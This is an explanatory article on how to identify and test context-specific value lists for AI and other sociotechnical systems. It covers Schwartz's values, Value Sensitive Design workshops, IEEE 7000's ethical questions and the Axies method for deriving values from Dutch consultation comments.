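# Identifying the Values That Matter in a Specific Context, and Testing the Result, for AI and Other Sociotechnical Systems

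## What context-specific values are and why general lists may not be enough

A value is an abstract ideal, such as freedom or safety, that motivates and justifies people's opinions and actions. Public bodies and developers who want a system to respect people's values must first establish which values are at stake, and that depends on where the system will be used. A municipality that asks its residents about wind turbines will hear different concerns from a ministry that gives its civil servants a chatbot. Value identification means finding out which values are relevant to a particular context. It produces a value list, with a name and a context-specific definition for each value.

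Psychologists and philosophers already have lists of general values that are meant to apply across cultures and situations, and using one takes far less work than making a new one. Some researchers in AI and design doubt that these lists are enough. They question what a planner or programmer can do after learning that security matters to people.

### Systems and stakeholders

The systems at issue consist of more than software. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, draw on a philosophical account in which the basic building blocks of a sociotechnical system are technologies, human agents and institutions, meaning social rules such as laws and habits rather than organisations. Their example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Whether the agency treats people fairly depends on the algorithm, but also on whether civil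 servants may depart from its advice, whether the agency gives priority to finding fraud or to avoiding unjust accusations, and whether citizens can appeal.

A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders comes from Value Sensitive Design, a family of methods for considering stakeholders' values throughout the design of a technology. The University of Washington's *Glossary* for its case studies in the field defines direct stakeholders as people who interact with the technology, and indirect stakeholders as people who are affected by it but don't interact with it. In the fraud case, the civil servant is a direct stakeholder and the benefit claimant is an indirect one, though the claimant has far more to lose.

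### Schwartz's ten general values

The best-known general list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found that his theory was the most commonly used model of values, appearing in 34 articles. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements he believes every human group faces: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, derives from the second and third, because groups hold together only if their members restrain impulses that would hurt others.

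| Value | Central goal | Side of the circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action; choosing, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
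| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that might harm others or violate norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one has frequent contact | Self-transcendence |
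| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order of a circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first. (Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition on the outside.) Neighbouring values have similar motivations, and values far apart tend to conflict. For example, achievement is compatible with power because someone who pursues personal success may well strengthen their social position. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because that person will have less to give to people who need their help. The circle has two main oppositions: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

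Given this circular arrangement, an attitude's correlations with the values should decline steadily in both directions around the circle, from the value it correlates with most strongly to the one it correlates with most weakly. Schwartz illustrates how values relate to attitudes with data from more than 35,000 European Social Survey respondents, who said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated with valuing universalism and hedonism, and disagreement with valuing conformity and tradition.

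*Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists six features that all ten values share. Values are beliefs tied to feelings. They refer to desirable goals, apply across actions and situations, and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people. Each person ranks them by importance, and the relative importance of several competing values, rather than any single value, guides what the person does.

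Schwartz holds that values influence action "when they are relevant in the context" and important to the actor, so context determines which values are relevant. He also claims that values transcend situations, which seems to rule out context-specific values by definition. Whether the list of values itself should change with context is still disputed.

### What makes a value context-specific

A context-specific value is a value that applies to a particular context and is defined for that context. For example, privacy clearly applies to information sharing on social media. Physical health probably does not, though it would apply in a different context, such as the health effects of computer use. Privacy also needs a specific definition because it has several meanings, including freedom from intrusion on one's solitude and control over how others collect, process and pass on information about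 oneself. The second meaning is the useful one for social media, and privacy defined this way is a context-specific value.

In the other example, the words change as well. Suppose a government wants to know citizens' priorities for the transition to green energy. It could ask them to weigh security against self-direction, both from Schwartz's list, or landscape preservation against energy independence. Advocates of local lists expect the second question to be easier for laypeople to answer and the answers to be more useful to the official who has to decide where to put the wind turbines. The official would learn little about turbines from a preference for security over self-direction, since by "security" a resident could mean a stable electricity supply or leaving the village as it is.

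Participants mix context-specific values with general ones. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), people discussing the use of language models in research repeatedly named scientific integrity and research reliability, which are specific to that setting. They also named sustainability, respect and human care, which they wanted to uphold well beyond it. Some used the general word "transparency" where others said "research understandability". A context-specific list will therefore often share words with general lists, so its definitions need to explain what those words mean in that context.

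### From a list to a collective ranking

Identifying values is a separate task from ranking them. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) divide value inference into three steps. The process starts from behavioural data, which they define as both people's choices and their justifications for them. They include choices because people often give incomplete and hypothetical answers when asked directly about their values, and justifications because a choice alone usually leaves its motive implicit.

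Value identification uses this material to produce a list of values for a given context. Value estimation uses the list and one person's choices and reasons to produce that person's value system, which is the order or weights they give the listed values. Value aggregation combines many individual value systems into a collective one, or into several if people fall into distinct camps. The word "elicitation" causes some confusion because writers use it both for drawing values out of people, which is identification, and for finding out how people prioritize values already on a list, which is not.

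Because the value list comes first, the later steps can't represent a value it omits. An individual value system is an ordering of the values on the list, and aggregation combines many such orderings into another ordering of the same values. Suppose the list for the energy consultation lacks landscape preservation, and a resident writes that turbines would ruin the view from the dike. Whoever estimates her value system must either file the remark under a listed value, perhaps tradition, or discard it. Filing it there overstates the importance of a value she may not care about, and discarding it makes her look indifferent to the landscape. Recruiting more residents won't help, since their remarks will go through the same list.

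Liscio and colleagues describe how someone might trace such an error to its source. They imagine Amber, a citizen in an online deliberation about COVID-19 rules, whose estimated value system differs noticeably from the collective one. A software agent working for her looks for the reason. The list may not cover what she cares about, in which case identification needs another look. The system may have misread her behaviour, which is an error in estimation. Or she may deny that she differs from the rest of society, which casts doubt on the aggregation. The agent can ask her why she supported a particular proposal and show her the values it inferred. It can also help her raise the matter with other participants, who may then update the list.

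This procedure is sensible for Amber, but it starts from a difference between her ranking and the collective one. If the list omits a value that most participants share, the omission distorts both rankings in much the same way, so the two may not differ. The errors that matter most to the outcome could therefore be the hardest to catch this way, which is a reason to test the list before anyone ranks it.

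### The case for local lists

Liscio and colleagues consider general lists of values too generic for practical applications, and add that experts drew them up without active participation by stakeholders. Part of the problem is relevance, because participants in a consultation have limited attention and every question about hedonism in an energy survey uses some of it. Liscio and colleagues favour context-specific lists, such as those produced with Axies, a method in which a small group derives values from written opinions with the help of language software.

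What a value means also depends on context. Kudina and van de Poel point out that, in the welfare-fraud case, there are several conflicting mathematical definitions of fairness. Choosing among them requires knowing what unfairness is likely in that setting and which people are most vulnerable to it. Listing "fairness" as a general value leaves that choice open. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) give the example of a polluting factory. One person defends it as good for the community because it brings jobs, while another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both appeal to the same abstract value. Tzeng and Dignum consider Schwartz's theory a good starting point, but usually too abstract to link values directly to behaviour.

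Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for typical situations in which a given value is important. The study covered 23 values, with roughly 35 people answering for each value in each country. Even within a country, no single example came up in half the answers for most values. The researchers found only two large differences between countries. One was for protecting the environment, where 62% of the Brazilians but 3% of the Indians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin.

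In a second study, 677 students in Brazil and Britain saw concrete examples and picked the value that each one best promoted. The British participants matched 110 of 137 examples to the value they came from, and the Brazilians matched 94 of 138. For "Living your own life and not following the crowd", 83% of the British chose freedom and 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline, which are on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle. The groups disagreed this widely on only five examples.

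This gives the argument from meaning moderate support at best. People think of different examples of a value but mostly recognise each other's. The study also compared countries, whereas the argument is about contexts, and one country contains many contexts. The Indian answers were hard to interpret, and the researchers left India out of the second study.

Finally, context can change how people prioritise their values. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. De Wet, Wetzelhütter and Bacher (2019), in *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire*, tested this with 52 sociology students in Austria and 61 in South Africa. The students filled in Schwartz's questionnaire without any context, then again with family and home in mind, and two weeks later with the university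 in mind. They appeared to hold one universal set of values, but the context they were thinking about somewhat influenced how they prioritised those values.

"Somewhat" is not a strong result, but thinking about home while sitting in a classroom is only a mild change of context, and the effect might be larger in a real dispute. The study also used a fixed list of values, so it could detect a change in ranking but could not show whether the students needed different values at home and at university.

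A related idea comes from AI evaluation. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose turning stakeholders' diffuse views of what matters in a setting into named, explicitly defined properties that an evaluation can measure. (This is Reva Schwartz, not the psychologist.) They ask whether a tool will deliver value to an organisation, so their properties need not be moral values, but they are named and defined in much the same way.

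### The case for general lists

Schwartz's list has been tested far more than any local list. Schwartz reports evidence for the circular structure in samples from 67 nations. He and his collaborators later divided the circle into 19 narrower values. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested the questionnaire for these values on 53,472 people, in 32 language versions. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. A Chinese study, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, also found that the theory applied well, although its participants' top priority differed from that of other cultures.

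*Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values* reports that an earlier questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, did not support Schwartz's theory among Black South African university students or Ugandan teachers, but that the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which replaced it for those groups, did. The first questionnaire may simply have been a poor instrument, or the theory's apparent universality may depend partly on how researchers ask about values.

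A shared list also allows comparison. If one town's list contains landscape preservation and another's contains peace and quiet, we can't tell which town cares more about its surroundings without first deciding how the two values relate. General values provide a common scale. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how well language models infer people's values from casual conversation, treats them as reliable benchmarks because they stay relatively stable over a person's life.

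Sharing a list is not quite enough for this, however. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, researchers checked the European Social Survey's 21-item questionnaire across countries. They could separate only seven values, and they could not establish that equal scores on those seven meant equal importance in different countries. Without that, comparing national averages may be meaningless. There is also no single general list to share. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) compares seven models, including those of Gouveia, Hofstede and Inglehart.

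Perhaps the best argument for a general list is that it guards against local blind spots. Schwartz observes that people are rarely conscious of how their values affect everyday decisions, and become aware of those values when an action brings ones they cherish into conflict. If so, people in a given context would tend to name the values in dispute there and overlook those that everyone takes for granted. A list that civil servants draw up for the fraud algorithm might omit something that claimants would have named at once. Going through ten broad values one at a time would at least make the civil servants consider whether each one matters.

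Some evidence suggests that the ten values are broad enough for this purpose. Local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey might lack, and these all correlated as expected with the existing ten. This suggests that the ten cover basic motives, but it doesn't show that their wording would make anyone think of landscape preservation.

Local lists also require someone to say where the context begins and ends, a difficulty that general lists avoid. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) calls a general structure for contexts very difficult to define. Contexts come at different levels of detail, and they can change quickly while a software agent is running, so the agent may apply a list made for a situation that no longer holds.

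## Identifying values with stakeholders: interviews, workshops and engineering standards

The most direct way to make a local value list is to ask the people who will live with the system. People act on many values they have never put into words, so asking them to name their values rarely reveals much. Researchers usually start from something concrete, such as a diary entry or a photograph, and work back to the values behind it. Many of the methods for doing this come from Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues began to develop in the 1990s.

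### Conceptual, empirical and technical work

Designers who follow Value Sensitive Design carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual work on the welfare-fraud algorithm, they work out whom the algorithm affects, which values are at stake, what "fairness" should mean in this setting and where it might conflict with efficiency. In the empirical work, they interview, survey or observe claimants and civil servants to find out what they care about. The technical work concerns the software itself. For instance, a risk score without reasons makes an appeal difficult, so the designers might look for a model that produces reasons with its scores.

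In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) describe a process that begins with the conceptual work and then checks it against empirical data. Friedman and her colleagues want designers to move back and forth between the investigations, but the starting point still matters because designers who begin with the conceptual work go into the first interview with their own ideas about which values are relevant.

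*About VSD*, an introduction on the value sensitive design website, separates the designers' values from those that the technology explicitly supports and those that stakeholders hold. For example, a ministry may want to save money and advertise its algorithm as accurate, while claimants mostly want someone to listen to them. If a list of values doesn't record whose they are, readers can easily mistake the ministry's aims for the public's.

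### From the boundary of the context to an agreed list

Someone has to define the context before interviewing anyone, and a narrow definition shuts out some values. If the ministry defines the context as "the scoring software", civil servants will talk about accuracy and workload. If it defines the context as "how people come under suspicion of fraud", claimants can talk about appeals and the shame of a false accusation. A very wide definition, however, leads back to the general lists of values.

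Recruitment can also change which group a study covers. Kwon and colleagues wanted people of any religion who prayed at least five times a week, and advertised in Korean and English to religious communities at a South Korean university. All eight people who joined were Christians aged 20 to 28. The researchers rightly limited their claims to Korean Christians, but a ministry using the same result could mistakenly apply it to everyone who prays.

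No project can interview everyone its system affects, so a team has to list the roles, judge how heavily the system affects each one and choose interviewees accordingly. Direct stakeholders are easy to find because they have accounts or work in the building, while indirect stakeholders may not even know that the system exists.

A team can try to fill that gap by working out the absent group's values itself. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* while preparing sessions with 18 designers. They identified the people who use AI design tools and the people whom the resulting designs may later affect, and worked out values for both groups. They used this analysis to draft interview questions and a value list for pilot participants, not as evidence. That seems reasonable for a study of designers, but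 it would be risky in a public project, because nobody from the absent group could correct a value that the team had wrongly attributed to them.

Then the team has to get people talking, and Value Sensitive Design offers several prompts for this:

- A value scenario is a short story about a technology after many people have used it for years. It includes people who never chose to use it, and it covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. Readers discuss which values are at stake in the story.
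- Envisioning Cards, which Friedman and David Hendry developed, pair a picture with a theme and a short exercise. The themes cover stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when use becomes widespread). A team might draw a card and spend ten minutes on who could be harmed if the whole city adopted the system.
- Photographs tie an interview to a real place or occasion. Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2012), in *Elicitation of situated values*, explored interviews of this kind, in which people explain what their own pictures show and why it matters. Someone who has photographed the kitchen table where the family does its paperwork can say a good deal about privacy without starting from the word.
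- Ethnography takes the researcher to where people use the technology. Tuomela, Iivari and Svento (2019), in *User Values of Smart Home Energy Management System*, studied households that had such systems. A home visit can bring out things that a resident wouldn't think to mention, such as who is allowed to touch the thermostat.

A design team can use scenarios and cards without any stakeholders present, but the result is then the team's guess about what stakeholders value. Photographs and home visits are harder to do without stakeholders, though they take much more time per person.

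Any prompt given to participants also steers their answers. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues asked each designer to choose one human value and design an AI tool around it in 20 minutes, with help from generative AI. The designers were still better at spotting potential harms than at describing what it would mean to fulfil the value. Asking what went wrong is therefore a productive way to begin, but it favours values that people can see being violated.

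After the interviews, researchers code the material by labelling passages, grouping the labels into themes and deciding which value each theme expresses. Kwon and colleagues noticed that participants kept prayer journals and preferred to pray somewhere secluded, and derived the value of self-reflection from these habits. Another team could have read the preference for seclusion as a desire for privacy, especially since some participants disliked praying where other churchgoers might judge them.

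One check on such choices is inter-rater reliability, which measures how far independent raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Kwon and colleagues report no such figure, and *Co-Constructing Alignment* deliberately omits the calculation. Both studies used reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the work rather than as error. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, two researchers grouped the material separately and then discussed their differences. This is a defensible way to explore what people mean, but an official who plans to build on a value list would want to know whether a second team would have found the same values, and neither study can show this.

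Finally, someone has to settle the list of values by merging near-duplicates, choosing names and writing definitions. Values can be lost in the process. A confident speaker can talk a group out of one, or an editor can merge "research understandability" into "transparency" and lose the part that was specific to research. It is also a poor reason to drop a value at this stage that few people mentioned it, since the only wheelchair user in a workshop may be the only person who mentions accessibility.

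### Whether to start from a ready-made list

Friedman and her colleagues list about a dozen values that often matter in information systems, including privacy, autonomy, trust, informed consent, accountability and freedom from bias. Designers can use the list as a prompt, much like the cards, by asking whether each value is at stake. Friedman and her colleagues have not presented it as complete.

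Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009), in *Values as Lived Experience*, object that designers who arrive with a list of values are likely to find those values and miss local ones, or to force what people say into the nearest category. They also object to settling the concepts before the fieldwork, and want designers to begin with people's own experiences.

Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design*, are more sympathetic to the method and would keep the lists. They want designers to tone down the claim that some values are universal and to make clear whose list it is and what setting it came from. They also want publications to include more of participants' own words and more about who the researchers are.

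A heuristic can't be faulted for being incomplete, but the objection is about what designers do with the list once they have it. A better defence of the list is that leaving it out also has drawbacks. *Co-Constructing Alignment* gave participants no list, to avoid priming them. The values it reports include accuracy, nuance, replicability and sustainability, but not privacy, although people who use a language model for research may well paste unpublished or confidential material into it. The method could explain the gap, because participants kept a diary of responses that didn't fit the situation, and a loss of privacy usually doesn't show in the response.

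Withholding a list of values doesn't remove priming either. The same researchers gave participants a definition of values, illustrated it with wanting to think "critically, creatively", and encouraged them to stay close to the context rather than use general words such as fairness and autonomy. Those instructions help people to be specific, but they also steer the answers.

It would make sense to ask open questions first and show participants the list afterwards to check for omissions. A list shown at the end can't influence what participants have already said, and it would probably have led those in the workshops on research to discuss privacy. This step takes perhaps half an hour. None of the studies here compared this order with alternatives, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

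### Questions from ethical theories

Asking people what they value also faces a philosophical objection. According to *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), starting from the specific technology avoids the problems of predefined lists, but critics say the results lack an ethical foundation. People may simply report what they want. Claimants and civil servants might all prefer a quick decision, but it wouldn't follow that the fraud algorithm should aim for speed.

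An engineering standard, IEEE 7000-2021, tries to supply that foundation. IEEE is an international association of engineers, and the standard (also issued as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000) sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. It draws on Value-based Engineering, an approach that the information-systems researcher Sarah Spiekermann developed. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, explain how a project team uses three ethical theories to find values:

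| Theory | What the team considers | A possible answer for a food-delivery app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences | The harms and benefits for stakeholders if people use the system at scale | Couriers ride dangerously to meet delivery times (safety) |
| Virtue ethics, which concerns a person's character | The long-term effects of use on the character of direct and indirect stakeholders | Customers grow impatient and stop treating couriers as people (respect) |
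| Deontology, which concerns duties | Personal maxims of universal importance that the system could undermine or support | Nobody should have to accept a job without knowing the pay (honesty) |

(The answers in the last column are invented for illustration.) The team labels each answer with the value behind it, and the values are then ranked and turned into system requirements. Bednar and Spiekermann favour using the theories together because each involves different reasoning and so leads to a different set of values. They also warn against relying mainly on utilitarianism, which can be used to excuse harm to the couriers if many more customers benefit.

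The researchers tested the ethical questions on 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on a bike courier app, 24 on a fictitious smart teddy bear and 35 on a real start-up's telemedicine platform. All the students first had about six hours of teaching on innovation planning and drew up a product roadmap, a standard business tool for planning features around technology, competitors and customers' needs. They then had six hours on the three theories and answered the ethical questions about the same product. The researchers coded more than 2,000 product ideas.

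The ethical questions led to more than three times as many value ideas as the roadmap did. These ideas also covered more kinds of value, such as social and individual values, and included more unusual values, such as human contact. Students also identified more potential harms, to a wider range of stakeholders, when they used the ethical questions. Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea only the first time a student had it, so if a student mentioned privacy in the roadmap and again under utilitarianism, it counted only for the roadmap. This rule lowered the total for the ethical questions, which makes the result more convincing.

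The comparison still favours the ethical theories. A roadmap isn't designed to find values, and nobody asked the students simply to list the values at stake, which would have been the obvious test of whether the theories add anything. The students considered the product once for the roadmap and three times for the ethical questions, so they might have had about three times as many ideas whatever the questions were. They also answered the ethical questions second, when they already knew the product. Answering the utilitarian question meant looking for harms, so it isn't surprising that the students found more of them.

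More ideas don't necessarily make a better value list. The researchers measured the number, variety and rarity of ideas because, they argue, any value idea could matter later in the design process. That is fair for brainstorming, but it doesn't show whether couriers would recognise the values that the students attributed to them. The study included no groups of couriers, parents or patients answering as such, and in the approach as Bednar and Spiekermann describe it, the innovation team answers the questions. The theories can make a team think harder about absent people, but those people still don't take part.

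### Researchers and their language models

The participants in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (January 2026) were 12 academics who used language models for research, some of them new to it and others expert. The researchers recruited them through personal networks, from fields including machine learning, design, communication studies and the humanities. For two weeks, the participants kept a diary of moments when a response didn't fit, noting what they had asked for, where the response went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended.

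They then met in four workshops of three people, each lasting about three hours. Each person presented two diary entries, and the group discussed what had happened, then why it mattered, and then what was at stake. One participant had asked the model for advice on protecting distressed interviewees, and it suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis would conflict with the study's focus on lived experience. That participant's group later set the goal of a model that would help researchers work "carefully and responsibly" with vulnerable groups. Other complaints were more mundane, such as invented sources, or publications on anti-slavery movements that came mostly from the American context.

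The researchers also found that participants held some values for the model and others for people. Participants wanted the model to be transparent, consistent, efficient and helpful. They spoke of integrity, diversity, care and respect as values for human conduct, and often wanted the model's qualities because they would support these. A value list should separate the two kinds, because a developer can test a model for consistency, but improving the model can't make a researcher honest.

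Only one group explicitly named a conflict between two values, reliability and sustainability. The researchers don't explain it further, but repeatedly prompting a model for a better answer uses more energy. The group wanted the model to admit when it couldn't give a precise enough answer, and to make users think about its environmental impact. There may be other conflicts that didn't come up in the workshops. The researchers grouped people from similar disciplines to make discussion easier, and three colleagues with similar training are more likely to agree than, say, a sociologist and the people she interviews.

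Participants often found it hard to identify the value at stake in a bad response, and harder still to turn that value into a design. In the second half of each workshop, they chose images as metaphors for how they wanted to work with the model and sketched controls for it. The controls included a world map that would show the geographical slant of an answer and a slider for trading off values. Several sketches remained abstract, and the researchers didn't build any of them.

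### Prayer as a contrasting case

Kwon and colleagues used similar methods to study prayer, where efficiency matters much less. Eight participants wrote 113 diary entries over two weeks, recording what they prayed about, where, and how they felt before and after. The researchers also interviewed them before and after the diary period to get more detail. They derived four values from this material: self-reflection, serenity, community, and authenticity, which they use to mean sincerity and a genuine connection with the divine.

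Effort was part of what made a prayer good. One participant tried ChatGPT, which wrote a complete prayer about his situation, but he found it unsatisfying because it left him nothing to think through. He preferred a Bible app that prompted him with questions. An academic who wants help with a literature review might well prefer the opposite, so on this point at least, the two contexts seem to need different lists of values.

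The researchers then designed four imaginary AI systems around the values and showed them to 21 Korean Christians, five of whom had kept diaries. The least popular was a chatbot, designed with authenticity in mind, that asks probing questions about a prayer. Only nine of the 21 were inclined to use it. One person compared it to an interview with a very analytical person who keeps asking questions, and another feared that prayer would turn into a conversation with something other than God. The most popular system, which 14 were inclined to use, searches a person's messages and photographs for things to be thankful for. Some participants objected that finding those things was the purpose of the prayer.

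The participants were reacting to one-page descriptions, so these numbers are weak evidence of what people would use. They do show that designers can identify the right value and still be far from a workable design. Authenticity clearly mattered to the participants, but while designing the systems, the researchers had already come to suspect that it was a condition all four had to meet rather than something one of them could provide.

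The second round was less useful as a check on the list itself, because Kwon and colleagues sorted the 21 people's remarks under the four values already on it. A fifth value would have been hard to notice, even if several people had mentioned it.

### How much the participants decided

Two common objections to participation need separate answers. One is that it is too small to mean much, and the other is that it is merely symbolic: an organisation consults people, thanks them and does what it had already planned. Sherry Arnstein made the classic version of the second objection in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which classed consultation without power as tokenism.

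A small sample is less of a problem for identifying values than for ranking them. A workshop with 12 people is too small to show how many researchers put reliability above sustainability, but even one participant may be enough to show that both belong on the list. Knowing when to stop interviewing is difficult. If the last few interviews produce no new values, the list may be nearly complete, but neither of the 2026 studies reports such a check, and Kwon and colleagues say that they weren't aiming for one. Interviews run by language models could make larger samples affordable, but these won't help if the additional people come from the same personal networks.

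The charge of symbolism is harder to answer, as the division of decisions in these studies suggests.

| Study | What participants decided | What researchers decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bednar and Spiekermann | Which values and product ideas to write down | The products, the questions and the coding |
| *Co-Constructing Alignment* | Which values were at stake, which problem to pursue and what the goal was | The context, the workshop exercises and the final themes |
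| Kwon and colleagues | What to record, and whether they would use each system | The four values and the four designs |

The participants in *Co-Constructing Alignment* had the most say, but even they had no control over a working system. That is acceptable in these exploratory studies, but it would be a serious fault for a ministry to run the same workshop and then claim that its staff had shaped the chatbot.

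Naming a value can achieve little when someone else makes the decision, as Wong (2025) describes in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*. A user experience worker at a large software company, whom Wong calls Francine, learned with her co-workers that a client was involved in harming migrant families. She and a colleague drafted a letter explaining why helping this client violated their values. Her immediate manager seemed supportive, but a senior executive more or less told them to do their jobs, and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client instead. Wong concludes that helping individual workers to identify ethical problems isn't enough, and that the organisation's processes have to change. A benefit claimant who spends an afternoon in a workshop has much less influence than Francine, who was an employee with a seemingly sympathetic manager.

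*Co-Constructing Alignment* warns that more participation can also burden participants, by shifting the work of correcting a system onto users who lack the time or the wish to do it. One participant in the study had no interest in learning prompting tricks. The paper argues that taking part should be optional, and that developers remain responsible for the harm their systems do.

A fairly good test of how much participants can decide is whether the organisation will accept "don't use it here" as an answer. People in both settings gave versions of it. Some of the academics saw not using the model as a legitimate choice, and one proposed a daily limit on its use. Several of the Christians didn't want AI in their prayers at all. Academics with imaginary designs can take such answers seriously without giving anything up. But a ministry that has already bought the chatbot can list authenticity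 or human care among its values and still have no intention of switching it off.

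## Deriving a value list from written opinions: the Axies method

A public consultation can collect tens of thousands of written comments in little more than a week, whereas a workshop reaches perhaps a dozen people. Many of the comments give the reasons behind people's choices, which interviewers work hard to get, but nobody has time to read them all. Axies, named after the Greek word for values, is a method for deriving a value list from such a collection. Software selects comments for a few people to read, and the readers then merge their notes into one list.

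It is hard to say directly which values matter in a context, so *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) has readers go through written opinions one at a time and name the value behind each. A reader who sees the comment "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona" can write down "mental health" without a theory of values. After a few dozen comments, the reader has a draft list and has also learned what people in that context argue about.

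Liscio and colleagues call the readers annotators. The method borrows from grounded theory, a qualitative research tradition in which researchers derive concepts from the data instead of from a prior theory. The annotators first work alone, which encourages different ideas, and then agree on a list together.

### The opinions and the people who wrote them

Axies needs a collection of short texts about one context, at least some of which express a value, explicitly or implicitly. In a Reddit discussion of the Covid-19 rules, for example, Liscio and colleagues found that freedom was mentioned explicitly, while health was only implied. The texts could be forum posts, tweets or blogs, but Liscio and colleagues used the results of two Dutch consultations.

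Both consultations were participatory value evaluations, surveys in which citizens advise their government on a set of policy options. The organisers choose the options beforehand and tell participants what effects each would have. Participants then recommend a package of options within the limits the government faces, and can explain their choices in writing. *Dutch public in favour of limited relaxation of coronavirus measures*, TU Delft's summary of one of these surveys, describes a game-like setting in which participants take the position of the Cabinet.

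The limits probably help to bring out values, because people who can't recommend every option have to decide what comes first and have more to explain. If Schwartz is right that people become aware of their values when those values conflict, then the time when they are choosing is a good time to ask for their reasons.

*Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) reports on the Covid-19 consultation of 29 April to 6 May 2020, in which 30,000 people advised on eight ways of relaxing the Dutch lockdown. One option, the source of the remark about loneliness, would have let nursing homes admit visitors again. Another would have lifted all restrictions for people who were immune, and one supporter wrote, "Someone's got to keep the economy going."

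The energy consultation took place at about the same time in Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality choosing among several policies for switching to renewable energy. It drew 1,376 residents. After removing comments that contained only punctuation or words such as "the" and "and", Liscio and colleagues had 59,461 opinions on Covid-19 and 3,221 on energy, roughly two per participant in both consultations.

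A value list made from these opinions depends on who wrote them and which options they were given. Explanations were optional, so the collection leaves out participants who chose options without explaining why, as well as anyone who never heard of the consultation. All eight Covid-19 options relaxed rules, so people who wanted stricter ones could argue for them only in comments about relaxing them.

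Axies also takes the context as given. Liscio and colleagues point out that the Covid-19 opinions came from residents and may not reveal the values of healthcare providers, whom they would treat as a separate context.

A context can also be too broad. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a software agent that plans trips in *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values*. During a pandemic, travelling safely means taking the car to avoid crowds, but at other times it means taking public transport, which has fewer accidents. Annotators given opinions on "travel" from both periods could easily file them all under safety, with a definition too vague for the agent to choose between car and public transport.

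The Covid-19 lists show some signs of this problem. The rules affected almost every part of life, and the annotators named values such as autonomy, pleasure and conformity, which could have come from a general list. For energy, a much narrower subject, they named landscape preservation, energy independence and "planning for rainy days".

Finally, the participants wrote in Dutch, which not all the annotators read fluently, so the researchers translated everything with MarianMT, a machine translation system. Translation can remove distinctions or add ones the writer didn't make. Dutch has one word, *veiligheid*, for both safety and security, and the translation has to use one or the other. An annotator who reads "safety" might define the value as protection from infection when the writer was worried about public order. Dutch-speaking annotators could have avoided this by reading the originals.

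### Choosing what the annotators read

In the first phase, exploration, each annotator builds a personal list of values, giving each value a name and some keywords. Annotators in the trial each spent a little over an hour on this. At one opinion a minute, three annotators would read about 200 opinions in total in that time, or about a third of one percent of the Covid-19 collection, so the choice of opinions matters a great deal.

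Axies is designed to show annotators opinions that are as different as possible from those they have already dealt with. A random sample would be repetitive. If a third of the comments were about loneliness, each annotator would spend a third of the hour on it.

To measure that difference, the software uses a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each opinion into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Opinions with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions, so the angle between two arrows shows how much the opinions differ. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

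The software also needs vectors for values, in order to work out which opinions resemble a value that the annotator has already noted. Let M be the model that turns text into a vector, and let v be a value with the name n and the keywords k₁ to kₘ. Then:

M(v) = [M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)] / ‖M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)‖

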